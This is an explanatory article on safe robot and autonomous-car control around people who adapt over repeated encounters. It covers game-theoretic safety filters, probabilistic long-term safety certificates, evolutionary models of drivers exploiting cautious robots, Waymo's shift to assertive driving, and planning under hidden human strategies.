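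Pandya and colleagues therefore approximate the solution with three neural networks. One estimates V, one chooses the robot's actions, and one chooses the opponent's. The robot and the opponent play against each other in simulation, and the software moves any opponent action outside the predicted range back into it. Training took 61 hours on one graphics card, compared with about five hours for a worst-case robot. All training happens before the robot meets anyone, so during an encounter the robot only updates its predictions and runs the trained network.

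### A thousand simulated encounters

Pandya and colleagues ran each controller through 1,000 trials with random starting positions and a limit of 15 seconds:

| Controller | Collisions | Task completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Safe set algorithm | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Worst-case game | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Game with predictions that ignore the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
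| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 27% faster than the worst-case robot. It had 19 collisions to the worst-case robot's 14, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in 1,000 trials. Nearly all of the time saved came from predicting how the person would respond to the robot's plan. A robot whose predictions ignored its own plan took 2.5 seconds, hardly faster than the worst-case robot. In one trial, the SLIDE arm went for a bottle straight away, the person switched from a bottle to a mug, and both had a clear path.

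The poor result for the safe set algorithm, a filter that works much like a barrier function, is weak evidence about filters of this kind. Pandya and colleagues used a basic version with hand-tuned settings, which sometimes called for more force than the arm could produce. They expect a properly tuned version to be nearly as safe as the worst-case robot.

Even the worst-case robot collided in 14 trials, although the person in these trials wasn't trying to hit it. The guarantee holds only for the exact solution of the game, which the neural network approximates. Some of the random starting positions may also have been outside the safe set. Pandya and colleagues leave checking the learned value function to later work, so SLIDE currently has a low measured collision rate but no proof that it is safe.

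The tests also included two kinds of person that SLIDE's prediction network had never seen. One was a stubborn person who never changed goal, whatever the robot did. SLIDE collided with this person in 1.8% of trials and took 2.0 seconds, almost the same as before. In one of these trials, the arm first tried to get the person to switch to another bottle, then backed off after a few steps and took a different object. It could do this because the range of allowed actions covered several behaviours, not only the most likely one.

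Collisions doubled to 3.8% with an adversarial person who always reached for whatever the robot seemed to be going for. This person's actions sometimes fell outside the range because they were the opposite of what the network had learned to predict. A commuter who closes the gap every time the car nudges would behave similarly. Pandya and colleagues don't report how the worst-case robot did against the adversarial person, so it isn't clear how much less protection SLIDE gives here. They suggest using SLIDE while its predictions are accurate and switching to the worst-case controller when they aren't.

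All of these results come from simulations in which a script controlling a two-jointed arm stood in for the person. The script was always set to reach for a different type of object from the robot's. If it estimated more than a 30% probability that the robot was going for an object of the same type as its own, it switched to the object the robot seemed least likely to choose. The same script had generated the prediction network's training data, so except in the stubborn and adversarial trials, the network was predicting behaviour it had been trained on. Real people are harder to predict. Each trial was also a single encounter, and the script had no memory of earlier trials, so the results don't show whether a person would tire of repeatedly giving up the bottle.

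### Other ways to use predictions safely

Pandya's thesis places this work in a wider programme. One part covers robots that are unsure what a person wants and how they will move to get it. According to the CMU Robotics Institute's *Proactive Safe Human-Robot Interaction*, the resulting Multimodal Safe Set Algorithm guarantees safety up to a chosen probability without making the robot too cautious. Other parts cover how a robot can influence a person's next action, goal or overall strategy.

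The thesis also extends the approach to language models, as Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) detail in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They define failure by outcomes, such as a collision or an overspent budget, and train a filter that replaces a risky output with a safer one.

One of their simulated driving tests is also relevant to robots. They trained a monitor to detect whether the very next action would cause a failure, and paired it with a recovery controller that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. With this pair in place, the driving model reached the goal hardly more often than it did without protection. The monitor tended to step in too late for the recovery controller to recover, so the controller's skill made little difference. A filter whose monitor and recovery controller had been trained together intervened earlier and did better.

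### Small risks over many steps

A controller that looks only one step ahead has a further problem when chance is involved. Suppose the car has a 0.999 probability of staying safe at each step and the risks are independent. The probability that it is still safe after 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

One merge in the driving study with 20 encounters lasted 75 steps, and the car would get through it safely with a probability of about 0.93. Over the study's 1,500 steps, that probability drops to 0.22. To raise it to 0.999 for all 1,500 steps, the risk at each step would have to be below about one in 1.5 million.

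Real risks aren't independent. If the car misjudges the commuter at one moment, it will probably misjudge her at the next, and most of the danger comes in the few seconds of a nudge. Even so, a one-step guarantee doesn't determine the risk over many steps. If the probability of failure is 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, the probability of getting through all of them without a failure could be as high as 0.999, if failures always occur together, or as low as zero, if no two ever do.

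Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety*, explain that long-term safety depends on the kind of noise in the robot's model. If disturbances have a known maximum size, a filter can leave room for the largest one and keep the robot safe indefinitely. Many models instead use noise with no maximum, such as noise that follows a bell curve. Very large disturbances are then rare but always possible, so every step carries some risk. Planning many steps ahead would capture the total risk, but the number of possible futures grows very quickly with the length of the plan, and the extra computation can make a car react too late.

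### Controlling the long-run probability one step at a time

Wang and colleagues belong to the research group of Yorie Nakahira, a control theorist at Carnegie Mellon University. They do the long calculation in advance. For each state s, they compute P_safe(s), the probability that the robot stays in the safe region for a chosen period if it keeps using its ordinary controller. During the encounter, a filter looks only one step ahead and checks how the next action changes P_safe.

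The designer chooses a tolerable risk, ε. The rule has the same form as a barrier function, with the margin of probability above 1 − ε in place of the distance from an obstacle:

expected rate of change of P_safe ≥ −α (P_safe(s) − (1 − ε))

If ε = 0.1, the target is 0.9. With α = 0.5 per step, a P_safe of 0.95 may fall by up to 0.025 in the next step, so the filter allows a nudge that would lower it by 0.02. If P_safe is 0.91, it may fall by only 0.005, so the filter blocks the same nudge and the car has to do something safer. At 0.9, the next action must not lower P_safe on average.

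Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, prove that, under their assumptions, if P_safe starts above 1 − ε and every action obeys the rule, its expected value never drops below 1 − ε. To get below the threshold, the expected value would first have to reach it and then keep falling, but at the threshold the rule requires it to stay level or rise. The guarantee is about an average over everything that might happen, so P_safe can still be well below 0.9 on an unlucky morning.

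In the researchers' simplest simulation, a point on a line had to stay above 1 while random disturbances moved it and its ordinary controller pulled it toward zero. To test the rules themselves, the researchers always took the riskiest action each rule allowed. Their rule kept the expected probability of safety near the target of 0.9, but it dropped under three earlier methods, which apply barrier conditions to the point's position.

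In a harder version, the controller lost all control of the point once it reached 1.5, which was still a safe position, and the point then drifted into the unsafe region. The earlier methods ended with an expected probability of safety of zero because they treated 1.5 like any other safe position. The new rule kept it at about 0.8, below the target of 0.9 that the listed settings imply. The proof assumes that the system behaves smoothly, and the loss of control at 1.5 breaks that assumption, which may explain the shortfall.

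"Long-term" is also limited here to a period that the designer picks for P_safe, which was 100 steps in these simulations. The period can be a fixed-length window that moves forward with the robot, or the time left until a fixed end. With a moving window, small risks can still add up from one window to the next. If twenty independent encounters are each safe with probability 0.9, the probability that all of them are safe is only 0.12. To cover a whole month, a designer has to calculate P_safe for the month or choose a much smaller ε.

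The calculation depends on a model of the person. In the 2024 version, the state can include the person, as it can a moving obstacle, and the person can react to the robot's position. The designer must know how the person's movement depends on the current state and how much it varies at random. The robot must measure that state accurately, and the person's behavior must follow the same pattern over time.

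These requirements are hard to meet for the commuter, because her current strategy z and adaptation state φ both affect how she reacts, and the car can't measure either. If she reacts differently after three weeks of nudges, a P_safe computed from her driving in the first week will be wrong. The filter would still calculate a P_safe above 0.9 and keep allowing nudges that were no longer safe.

Later work relaxes some of this. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (2025) proves a similar result for systems with hidden variables whose effects can't be fully determined from data. In *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025), the controller keeps a probability distribution over unknown parameters, updates it while running, and aims to keep the expected long-run safety under that distribution above 1 − ε. People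 can also state safety requirements in ordinary language, which a language model turns into a mathematical definition of the safe region. One of the unknown parameters could describe how readily the commuter gives way. The car could then revise its estimate of her each morning, though it would also need a model of how its own nudges change her.

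## How people change after repeated encounters with robots

Worst-case safety methods leave out what drivers learn from a car that always yields. Zhang and colleagues found that such a car encourages aggression in a lane change, one of four traffic situations in their model. The effect on safety differs between the four. They also propose a policy for robots that takes drivers' learning into account. Their results are exact, given the assumptions. Evidence from real people is patchier and comes mostly from short experiments.

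### Payoffs people notice and risks they don't

In the model, large populations of drivers and robot cars meet in pairs, one driver with one robot. Each side enters an encounter intending to be either cautious or aggressive. A cautious robot slows down and keeps a safety distance that depends on the other vehicle's speed, while an aggressive one ignores that distance. Let c_H and c_R be the shares of people and robots, respectively, that are cautious. A c_R of 0.7 could mean that 70% of robots are always cautious, or that every robot is cautious 70% of the time.

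Zhang and colleagues got their numbers by simulating two cars that meet on a narrow paved road with gravel beside it, with settings chosen to represent four kinds of traffic situation. For an intersection with stop signs, which they call Type A, the results were:

| Driver | Robot | Driver's reward | Robot's reward | Crash risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 65.51 | 65.51 | 0.00078 |
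| Cautious | Aggressive | 17.93 | 96.80 | 0.00109 |
| Aggressive | Cautious | 96.80 | 17.93 | 0.00109 |
| Aggressive | Aggressive | −69.23 | −69.23 | 0.00147 |

The rewards include everything people consider when deciding how to drive, such as lost time. A driver does best by pushing in against a cautious robot, but if both push in, both do very badly. Game theorists call this a chicken game, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses.

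The model keeps crash risks separate because the people in it ignore them. No driver could tell from experience whether the risk was 0.00078 (about one crash in 1,300 encounters) or 0.00109 (about one in 900). Drivers who crash may stop driving, so the experience of those still driving makes the road look safer than it is. Robots can estimate the risk by pooling records from a whole fleet.

### How people drift toward what pays

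People in the model gradually switch to whichever behaviour has been earning more. One of the rules that Zhang and colleagues use for this is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

rate of change of c_H = c_H × (reward for caution − average reward)

If cautious drivers receive lower rewards than the average driver, their share shrinks. In the simulation, each driver looks at another chosen at random and is more likely to copy them the better they are doing by comparison. The paper also uses two other rules for comparing rewards, and a mixture of all three. All of these change c_H in the same direction, but at different speeds.

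The direction depends on how often robots yield. At the stop sign, a driver can expect

- 65.51 c_R + 17.93 (1 − c_R) from caution
- 96.80 c_R − 69.23 (1 − c_R) from aggression

The two are equal when 118.45 c_R = 87.16, so the threshold share of cautious robots, L, is 87.16 / 118.45 = 0.736. If more than 73.6% of robots are cautious, drivers do better by being aggressive, and c_H falls toward 0. If fewer are, drivers do better by being cautious, and c_H rises toward 1. At exactly 73.6%, drivers have no reason to change.

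### Three policies at the stop sign

The average crash risk weights each of the four outcomes by how often it happens:

risk = 0.00078 c_H c_R + 0.00109 [c_H (1 − c_R) + (1 − c_H) c_R] + 0.00147 (1 − c_H)(1 − c_R)

Suppose first that robots always yield, so c_R = 1. If all drivers were cautious too, the risk would be 0.00078. But c_R is above the threshold, so drivers turn aggressive until none are cautious (c_H = 0). Every encounter then pairs an aggressive driver with a cautious robot, and the risk is 0.00109, 40% higher.

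Robots could instead play the equilibrium of the game, in which both sides are cautious with probability L and neither can gain by changing. Both are then cautious in 0.736² = 54.1% of encounters, exactly one is in 38.9%, and neither is in 7.0%. The risk is

0.541 × 0.00078 + 0.389 × 0.00109 + 0.070 × 0.00147 ≈ 0.00095

Zhang and colleagues propose a third policy, which keeps robots at the threshold but first gets all the drivers to be cautious. With c_H = 1 and c_R = 0.736, the risk is

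0.736 × 0.00078 + 0.264 × 0.00109 ≈ 0.00086

No stable arrangement at this intersection is safer. The ideal of 0.00078 requires every robot to be cautious, and drivers would then start taking advantage of them.

To reach this state, the robots adjust c_R as people change:

c_R = L − G (1 − c_H)

G is a positive number that sets how strongly they react. With G = 1 and 90% of drivers cautious, c_R is 0.636. That is below the threshold, so a cautious driver gets about 48 and an aggressive driver about 36. More drivers then become cautious, and c_R rises back to 0.736.

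In the final state, robots still drive aggressively in about a quarter of encounters, and reaching that state can require them to do so more often. If half the drivers have already become aggressive, the formula gives a c_R of 0.236. The crash risk is then about 0.0012, higher than if the robots had kept yielding. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these early effects matter for safety but leave measuring them to later work.

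The remedy also has a cost for drivers. Their average reward under each policy follows from the same table:

| Robots' policy | c_R | c_H in the long run | Crash risk | Driver's reward | Robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 1 | 0 | 0.00109 | 96.8 | 17.9 |
| Equilibrium | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.00095 | 52.9 | 52.9 |
| Hold at the threshold | 0.736 | 1 | 0.00086 | 52.9 | 73.8 |

Holding robots at the threshold prevents 23 crashes per 100,000 encounters compared with always yielding, and it raises the combined reward of drivers and robots. But the drivers' reward falls by nearly half, while the robots' quadruples. A company proposing this would have to persuade the public that its cars were pushing in for everyone's safety and not just to save their passengers time.

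### Where yielding remains the safest policy

The result for the stop sign doesn't hold everywhere. These are the crash risks in all four situations, with the threshold worked out from each one's rewards:

| Situation | Both cautious | One aggressive | Both aggressive | Threshold L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (Type A) | 0.00078 | 0.00109 | 0.00147 | 0.736 |
| Narrow road with falling rocks (Type B) | 0.00147 | 0.00134 | 0.00172 | 0.946 |
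| Lane change (Type C) | 0.00058 | 0.00073 | 0.00150 | 0.014 |
| High-speed lane change (Type D) | 0.00057 | 0.00044 | 0.00077 | 0.166 |

An encounter on the narrow road or in the high-speed lane change is safest when exactly one side is aggressive. On the narrow road, where rocks are falling, two cautious drivers spend longer in danger while they work out who goes first. In the lane change, slowing down to be polite is hazardous because traffic is fast. Robots that always yield produce the safest combination, because the drivers around them all become aggressive.

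The ordinary lane change is the case closest to the commuter's merge. Its threshold is so low that robots would have to be aggressive in almost 99% of encounters to keep drivers cautious. The crash risk would then be 0.000728, compared with 0.00073 if they always yielded. The commuter may well learn not to let in a car that always waits, but by these numbers the car can't make the road noticeably safer by driving aggressively.

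The model is best read as a demonstration that yielding can backfire. It includes no human participants, and its rewards and risks all come from a simulation. People and robots can intend only to be cautious or aggressive, and they can't switch during an encounter. The rewards also stay fixed, although they would change if a driver resented being cut off by robots or enjoyed beating them.

### Do people exploit cautious machines?

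Zhang and colleagues cite a laboratory game in which Hirokazu Shirado, one of their co-authors, and the sociologist Nicholas Christakis placed programmed bots in a network of people who could choose whether to cooperate. People took advantage of the bots that always cooperated, and most eventually stopped cooperating with them. In another laboratory game they cite, people were especially unwilling to cooperate once they realised they were dealing with a machine. Neither experiment involved driving, where pushing in can get a person hurt.

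The driving evidence partly supports the model. Drivers' gains grew in the merging study by Mun and colleagues, and Alhuraish and colleagues measured smaller typical gaps in front of Waymos. Both results suggest that some drivers take more advantage of a cautious car. But the model predicts that everyone becomes aggressive, and neither study found this.

Less evidence supports the idea that robots can make people cautious by pushing in. Drivers in the 45 + 10 participant study yielded less over time to a car designed to slow them down. They may have learned that the car would eventually back off, which would make it a cautious robot in the model's terms, or they may have disliked giving way. The model's remedy works only if the first explanation is right, because a robot can stop backing off but can't easily stop people from resenting it.

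### Robotaxis that stopped giving way

Waymo's cars in San Francisco used to behave much like the robots that always yield. In an NPR interview, WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), the reporter Katherine Bindley says that a Waymo would always let the other car go first when both reached a four-way stop together. By late 2025, Waymos were more likely to take their turn.

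*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) collects accounts of the change from passengers, other drivers and pedestrians. One driver saw two Waymos change lanes together in a tunnel where she had never seen anyone do so. A man on a pedestrian crossing was startled when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front. In September 2025, police in San Bruno pulled a Waymo over for an illegal U-turn.

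Waymo deliberately made its cars more assertive, though it says it designs them to respect the rules of the road. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and that the company couldn't have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. For example, the cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. Ludwick doesn't claim that assertive cars teach other drivers to behave better.

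If the stop-sign model is right, a small change of this kind could increase the risk. Suppose robots go from yielding every time to yielding 90% of the time. Drivers still have no reason to become more cautious, because 90% is above the threshold of 73.6%, but in some encounters both sides are now aggressive. The risk rises from 0.00109 to 0.00113. It keeps rising to about 0.00119 as c_R falls toward the threshold, and drops only once drivers begin to change. However, a Waymo that takes its turn at a stop sign is not necessarily aggressive in the model's sense, which means ignoring a safe distance.

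The crash figures so far show no sign of harm. At the time of Bindley's article, Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had. In a Waymo analysis of more than 270 million miles through June 2026, the reduction was 95%, and there were 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. These totals mix miles driven before and after the change, so they can't isolate its effect. They also include only crashes that involve a Waymo, so they would miss a crash in which a driver who had picked up bad habits from Waymos hit someone else.

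Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in November 2026, California regulators banned Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after a string of incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide and recalled the cars to fix how they handle closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections. These problems involve reading the road and following instructions, and they provide little evidence about how assertively the cars drive in ordinary traffic.

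The reports describe how the cars changed but don't establish whether other people changed in response. Researchers could test this by comparing how closely drivers cut in front of Waymos before and after the update, using cut-ins between human-driven cars in the same places as a baseline. Waymo's cars already record the necessary data.

### Driving assistance and taking turns

A machine can also change how people treat each other. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), 300 people played the game of chicken using small robotic cars, which they drove over the internet with the help of an onboard camera. Two players started at opposite ends of a single-lane road and drove toward each other. Each could earn up to $1.50 a round, but earned less the longer they took. Leaving the road to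 let the other pass cut a car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could do well by taking turns to give way.

The researchers varied the help the cars gave. With autobraking, a car stopped once when it got close to an obstacle, and the player then had to decide what to do. With autosteering, the car swerved off the road by itself at the last moment. Some pairs had both, and others got only a warning. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

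Autosteering changes which choice pays. Suppose that a clear run is worth 10 and that swerving by choice costs 4:

| Your choice | The other goes straight | The other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, no autosteering | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight, with autosteering | 7 | 10 |
| Swerve | 6 | 6 |

Without autosteering, a player who expects the other to go straight should swerve. With it, the car's automatic swerve lowers the player's payoff by only 3 in this example, so going straight is better whatever the other player does. Both go straight and get 7 each. They would average 8 if they took turns swerving, but neither has a reason to go first.

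The players behaved much as this predicts. The table shows the share of rounds in which one player gave way as part of a pattern of taking turns:

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Autobraking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Autosteering | 0% | 0% |
| Autobraking and autosteering | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Payoffs alone don't easily explain the last row. When a car had both systems, the automatic stop and slow swerve reduced a player's payoff more than giving way by choice did, so taking turns should have been worthwhile again. Players still rarely took turns, even when they could send messages. Shirado and colleagues think the two systems affect people differently because autobraking gives them more time to decide, while autosteering makes the decision for them.

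The assistance also had clear benefits. Without messages, pairs with only a warning crashed in 10.7% of rounds, and autosteering significantly reduced crashes. Autobraking didn't reduce them, but it made people more generous. Without messages, one player gave way in 48.6% of rounds with autobraking, compared with 34.6% with only a warning. An engineer who looked only at collisions would choose autosteering, even though people using it had stopped taking turns.

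A further experiment with 60 of the 300 participants tested whether the effect lasted. Some pairs drove with autosteering for five rounds and then without it for five, and the researchers told them about the switch. The damage to cooperation persisted after the autosteering ended. The experiment measured an unintended influence, but it followed that influence for only five short rounds, and the players were strangers who had had no chance to build trust. Neighbours who have taken turns at the same junction for years might recover faster.

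In a follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) had 120 pairs play the game with either physical or virtual robot cars, with or without autosteering and messages. People who drove the physical cars had fewer conflicts and took turns more. Autosteering again reduced collisions but discouraged people from taking turns, and it outweighed the benefit of the more realistic setting.

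If people are less considerate when they know that the cars aren't real, the simulator studies of merging may exaggerate how readily people exploit a cautious robot. But even the physical cars in the experiments behind that finding were small models on a tabletop-style landscape, and nobody could get hurt.

### Dependence and loss of skill

A robot that helps someone at home every day could change them more than a car they pass for ten seconds. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the risks of robots that learn about one person and adapt to them. One risk is the erosion of autonomy, in which people gradually lose the ability, opportunity or motivation to decide and act for themselves. The review draws on published research and three workshops, not a new experiment. Two of the workshops featured debates among experts in robotics, psychology, law and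 other fields.

The harm can build up without anyone intending it. Suppose that a robot helps a man recovering from a stroke to make breakfast:

1. It learns that he struggles to open jars and starts to open them before he tries.
2. He gets less practice, and his grip and confidence recover more slowly.
3. The robot records that he no longer opens jars and takes over more of the task.

Breakfast is ready sooner every week, and he may well be pleased. Andriella and colleagues warn that this will count as an improvement by a system's usual measures of success, such as efficiency and engagement. The robot would also meet the narrow definition of influence.

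The review argues that in care and education this could lead to learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they have come to believe their efforts make no difference. It also predicts that brief encounters will do less lasting damage than long ones. Both ideas are plausible, but the review offers little direct measurement of either in people who use robots. Its example from elder care is a resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal used as a companion for people with dementia. This single case shows attachment, but not that the resident lost any skill. The review also suggests that overworked health staff who leave decisions to a robot may lose track of how a patient is doing.

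In one study with repeated sessions, participants tended to trust a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. This could be the beginning of dependence, or they may just have found the robot reliable. In another study, students learned more from a personalised robot tutor that was physically present than from a similar tutor that appeared on a screen or was only a voice. Robots can therefore help people build skills, but this probably depends on whether they make the person practise.

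Andriella and colleagues suspect that studies of human-robot interaction look for benefits more often than for risks, and note that most evaluations of personalised robots concentrate on efficiency, engagement or short-term success. They recommend measuring people's skills and confidence over time. For the man making breakfast, that could be as simple as having him open a jar without help once a month. They also want people to be able to override the robot and designers to plan for its removal, since someone who has relied on it for years may be unable to cope when it is taken away.

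### Longer studies

Following the same people for long enough is difficult even when the robot works. In *RoboCafé in the Open*, Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026) ran a coffee-making robot in a university building for 12 days over three weeks. The robot talked with customers and kept summaries of their earlier visits. It received 148 orders from 108 people, so at most 40 were repeat orders. It identified returning customers by the email address they typed in, but this was so unreliable that the researchers had to identify people from video afterwards.

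Pineda and colleagues observe that most studies of robots in public places look at isolated encounters or combine encounters with different people. Both approaches can mislead. If customers chat less with a robot in its third week, they may have become bored with it, or the talkative customers may have stopped coming. Researchers can tell which happened only by observing the same people repeatedly.

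The largest planned effort to collect such observations is the Center for Human and Robot Co-Adaptation, which the University of Texas at Austin announced on 27 August 2026. It grew out of a campus project described in UT Austin's *Living and Working With Robots*. "Co-adaptation" means that the person and the robot both change as they interact. According to UT Austin's *UT To Lead NSF Center*, 39 researchers from six universities will study how this happens over months and years. The US National Science Foundation is providing about $30 million through an award that runs from September 2026 to August 2031.

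The researchers will put assistive robots in houses, dormitories, cafés, a museum, a rehabilitation hospital and homes for older people. One set of projects will develop robots that keep learning new tasks from the people they help. Another will study how one person and one robot adapt to each other, including how a robot can infer someone's values and how each can learn to trust the other to the right degree. A third will look at groups and communities, where a robot also has to follow local norms. An internal ethics board will oversee the work and develop procedures for consent and opting out.

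These settings are better than a driving simulator for studying dependence and skill. A hospital could measure what patients can do before they use a robot, while they use it and after it is gone. To show that the robot caused any change, the researchers would also need to follow similar patients without one, because people in rehabilitation often improve anyway and people in elder care often decline. The centre plans to focus on assistive and service robots, so its work is unlikely to show how a year of merging beside robotaxis affects a commuter.

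## Planning for influence over many encounters

If the commuter adapts to the car, each nudge affects later merges as well as today's. The car can plan for this if it has a model of how she adapts. Sagheb and colleagues use the two-speed model to build a planner that chooses actions by their total reward over the whole series of encounters. They call it a unified framework because several earlier planners can be derived from it by adding simplifying assumptions.

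### The planning loop

The framework puts the physical situation s, the person's current strategy z and her adaptation state φ into a single state:

x = (s, z, φ)

The model predicts her action from s and z, so the next x depends only on the current x and the car's action, with some randomness where her response is uncertain. The planning problem therefore has one decision-maker, the car, although it controls much of x only indirectly.

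Because z and φ are hidden, the car works in a loop:

1. Start with a belief about z and φ.
2. Pick the action with the highest expected total reward over all the remaining steps of all the encounters.
3. Carry it out and observe how she responds.
4. Use Bayes' rule to shift probability toward the values of z and φ that make her response likely.
5. Allow for any change in z and φ that the car's own action may have caused, then go back to step 2.

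When a new merge begins, the cars' positions start afresh but the belief carries over.

Suppose the commuter follows one of two rules. Under the first, she usually makes room for a nudge and holds her speed only 20% of the time. Under the second, she treats nudges as a bluff and holds her speed 60% of the time. The car initially assigns the second rule a probability of 20%. Each time she holds her speed against a nudge, the odds of the second rule triple. If she does so every morning, its probability rises to 43% after one morning, 69% after two and 87% after three.

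In the original merge table, a nudge earns the car 6 if she eases off and −4 if she holds, and waiting earns at least 2. A nudge is therefore worth 4 on average under the first rule and nothing under the second. Now let the car's behaviour change her rule. She switches to the second one for good once the car has nudged her in more than three of the last six merges. Over 20 merges, three cars would do as follows:

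| Car's behaviour | Nudges | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nudges every time | 20 | 16 |
| Nudges until she switches, then waits | 4 | 48 |
| Nudges every other time | 10 | 60 |

The second car responds well to the change in her but still causes it. Only the third car avoids causing it, and finding its plan requires a model of how φ changes. The third car could earn 2 more by also nudging in the last merge, because there are no later merges to spoil. A planner with a fixed horizon gives no weight to what kind of driver she is after the horizon ends.

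### Why the problem is hard to solve

With only s visible, this is a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP). "Markov" means that the present x contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. Write h for the hidden pair (z, φ). Steps 4 and 5 of the loop then become one formula:

b′(h′) ∝ Σ over h of P(h′ | s, a_R, a_H, h) × P(a_H | s, h) × b(h)

Here b is the old belief and b′ is the new one. The middle factor gives more weight to values of h under which her action was more likely, and the first factor accounts for how h may have changed since then.

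If the planner could not observe any part of x directly, it would need a belief over all of x. With 1,000 possible physical situations and four combinations of z and φ, that belief would contain 4,000 probabilities. A MOMDP planner needs only four, because it observes the physical situation directly. *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability* (2020) gives the general form of the belief update and describes this reduction as the main advantage of MOMDPs.

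Choosing the action is harder than updating the belief. With n steps to go, the best achievable total is

V_n(s, b) = max over a_R of { expected reward now + expected value of V_(n−1)(s′, b′) }

For each action, the car has to consider each response she might make, the belief it would then hold, and the best action from there. Three actions and two responses give six continuations at every step, and about 10⁵⁸ possible sequences over the 75 steps of one merge.

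*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (Kurniawati, 2021) reviews the wider class of problems in which a planner must act on beliefs. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Exact methods took hours on problems with fewer than 30 states. The first approximate solver to do well on a larger problem, with 870 states, took about 50 hours. It did so by examining only a sample of the beliefs the robot might reach, and later solvers build on the same idea.

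### Searching by sampling

Sagheb and colleagues use one of these solvers, POMCPOW, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, designed for problems in which positions and speeds can take any value. Before each action, it builds a tree of possible futures by running many short simulations:

1. It draws a guess at z and φ from the current belief.
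2. It simulates an encounter with a person who has those values, moving down the tree. At each step it prefers actions that have earned a high average reward so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried.
3. When it reaches a part of the tree it hasn't explored, it finishes the simulation with a simple default policy to get a rough estimate of the remaining reward.
4. It uses the total to update the average for every action it took on the way.

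The robot then carries out the action with the highest average, observes the result and builds a new tree.

Two simulations almost never produce the same speed or steering angle, so each would normally start a new branch and the tree would never get past its first step. POMCPOW therefore caps the number of branches at kN^α, where N is the number of visits to that point. With k = 2 and α = 0.5, a point with 100 visits has at most 20 branches, and later simulations reuse them. Each branch collects many guesses about the hidden state, and the solver weights each guess by how well it explains the simulated observation.

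Sunberg and Kochenderfer show that without the weights, each branch holds a single guess, so the solver plans as if one more step will reveal everything hidden. This assumption, known as the QMDP approximation, gives a robot no reason to act just to gather information. In one of their tests, an agent on a number line earns 100 points for stopping at zero and loses 100 for stopping anywhere else, but it can read its position accurately only near 10. POMCPOW went to 10 first and averaged 56 points, while a QMDP planner headed straight for zero and averaged −6.

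Driving may not need this ability. In simulated lane changes among drivers with hidden habits, the version without weights scored nearly as well as POMCPOW (29.6 versus 30.9) because the car learned enough just by watching the traffic.

Sagheb and colleagues call the solutions from such solvers near-exact, which is optimistic for a long series of encounters. One of their simulations has 100 encounters of 120 steps each, and no search tree extends to 12,000 steps. Kurniawati notes that on realistic robotics problems, even solvers that can measure their own error often stop before reaching the accuracy their designers wanted.

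The amount of computation also grows with the number of people, because each person has their own z and φ. With four combinations per person, the belief covers 1,024 combinations for five people and more than a million for ten. Sagheb and colleagues tested only one robot with one person and left open which simplifications would work for a group. Mun and colleagues reduced the computation for a single driver by dropping the tree. Their controller compares 100 candidate plans, predicts one course for the driver's hidden state under each, and takes about 0.11 seconds per step.

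### Simplifying the problem

Sagheb and colleagues show that a designer can reach other planners by changing what z and φ contain and when the robot expects to know them:

| Planner | z | φ | When the robot expects to know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full framework | Current strategy | Changes in response to the robot | Perhaps never |
| Hidden-strategy | Current strategy | Fixed | At the next step |
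| Leader-follower | The robot's own plan | Left out | Already knows |
| One-step | The person's reward | The person's estimate of the robot's reward | In two steps |

The designer gets the hidden-strategy methods by fixing φ and making the QMDP assumption. This splits the problem into two easier ones. The robot first makes its best single guess at the hidden state, then plans as if that guess were correct.

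In the leader-follower model, the designer assumes that the person can see the robot's next H actions, and z represents those actions. The robot knows its own plan, so nothing is hidden from it and it doesn't need a belief about z.

These derivations are useful because they show what each planner ignores, and both of the earlier kinds ignore how a robot changes φ. The derivations don't show that the framework describes people correctly. Its functions g_s and g_l can take almost any form, so it is unsurprising that earlier models fit.

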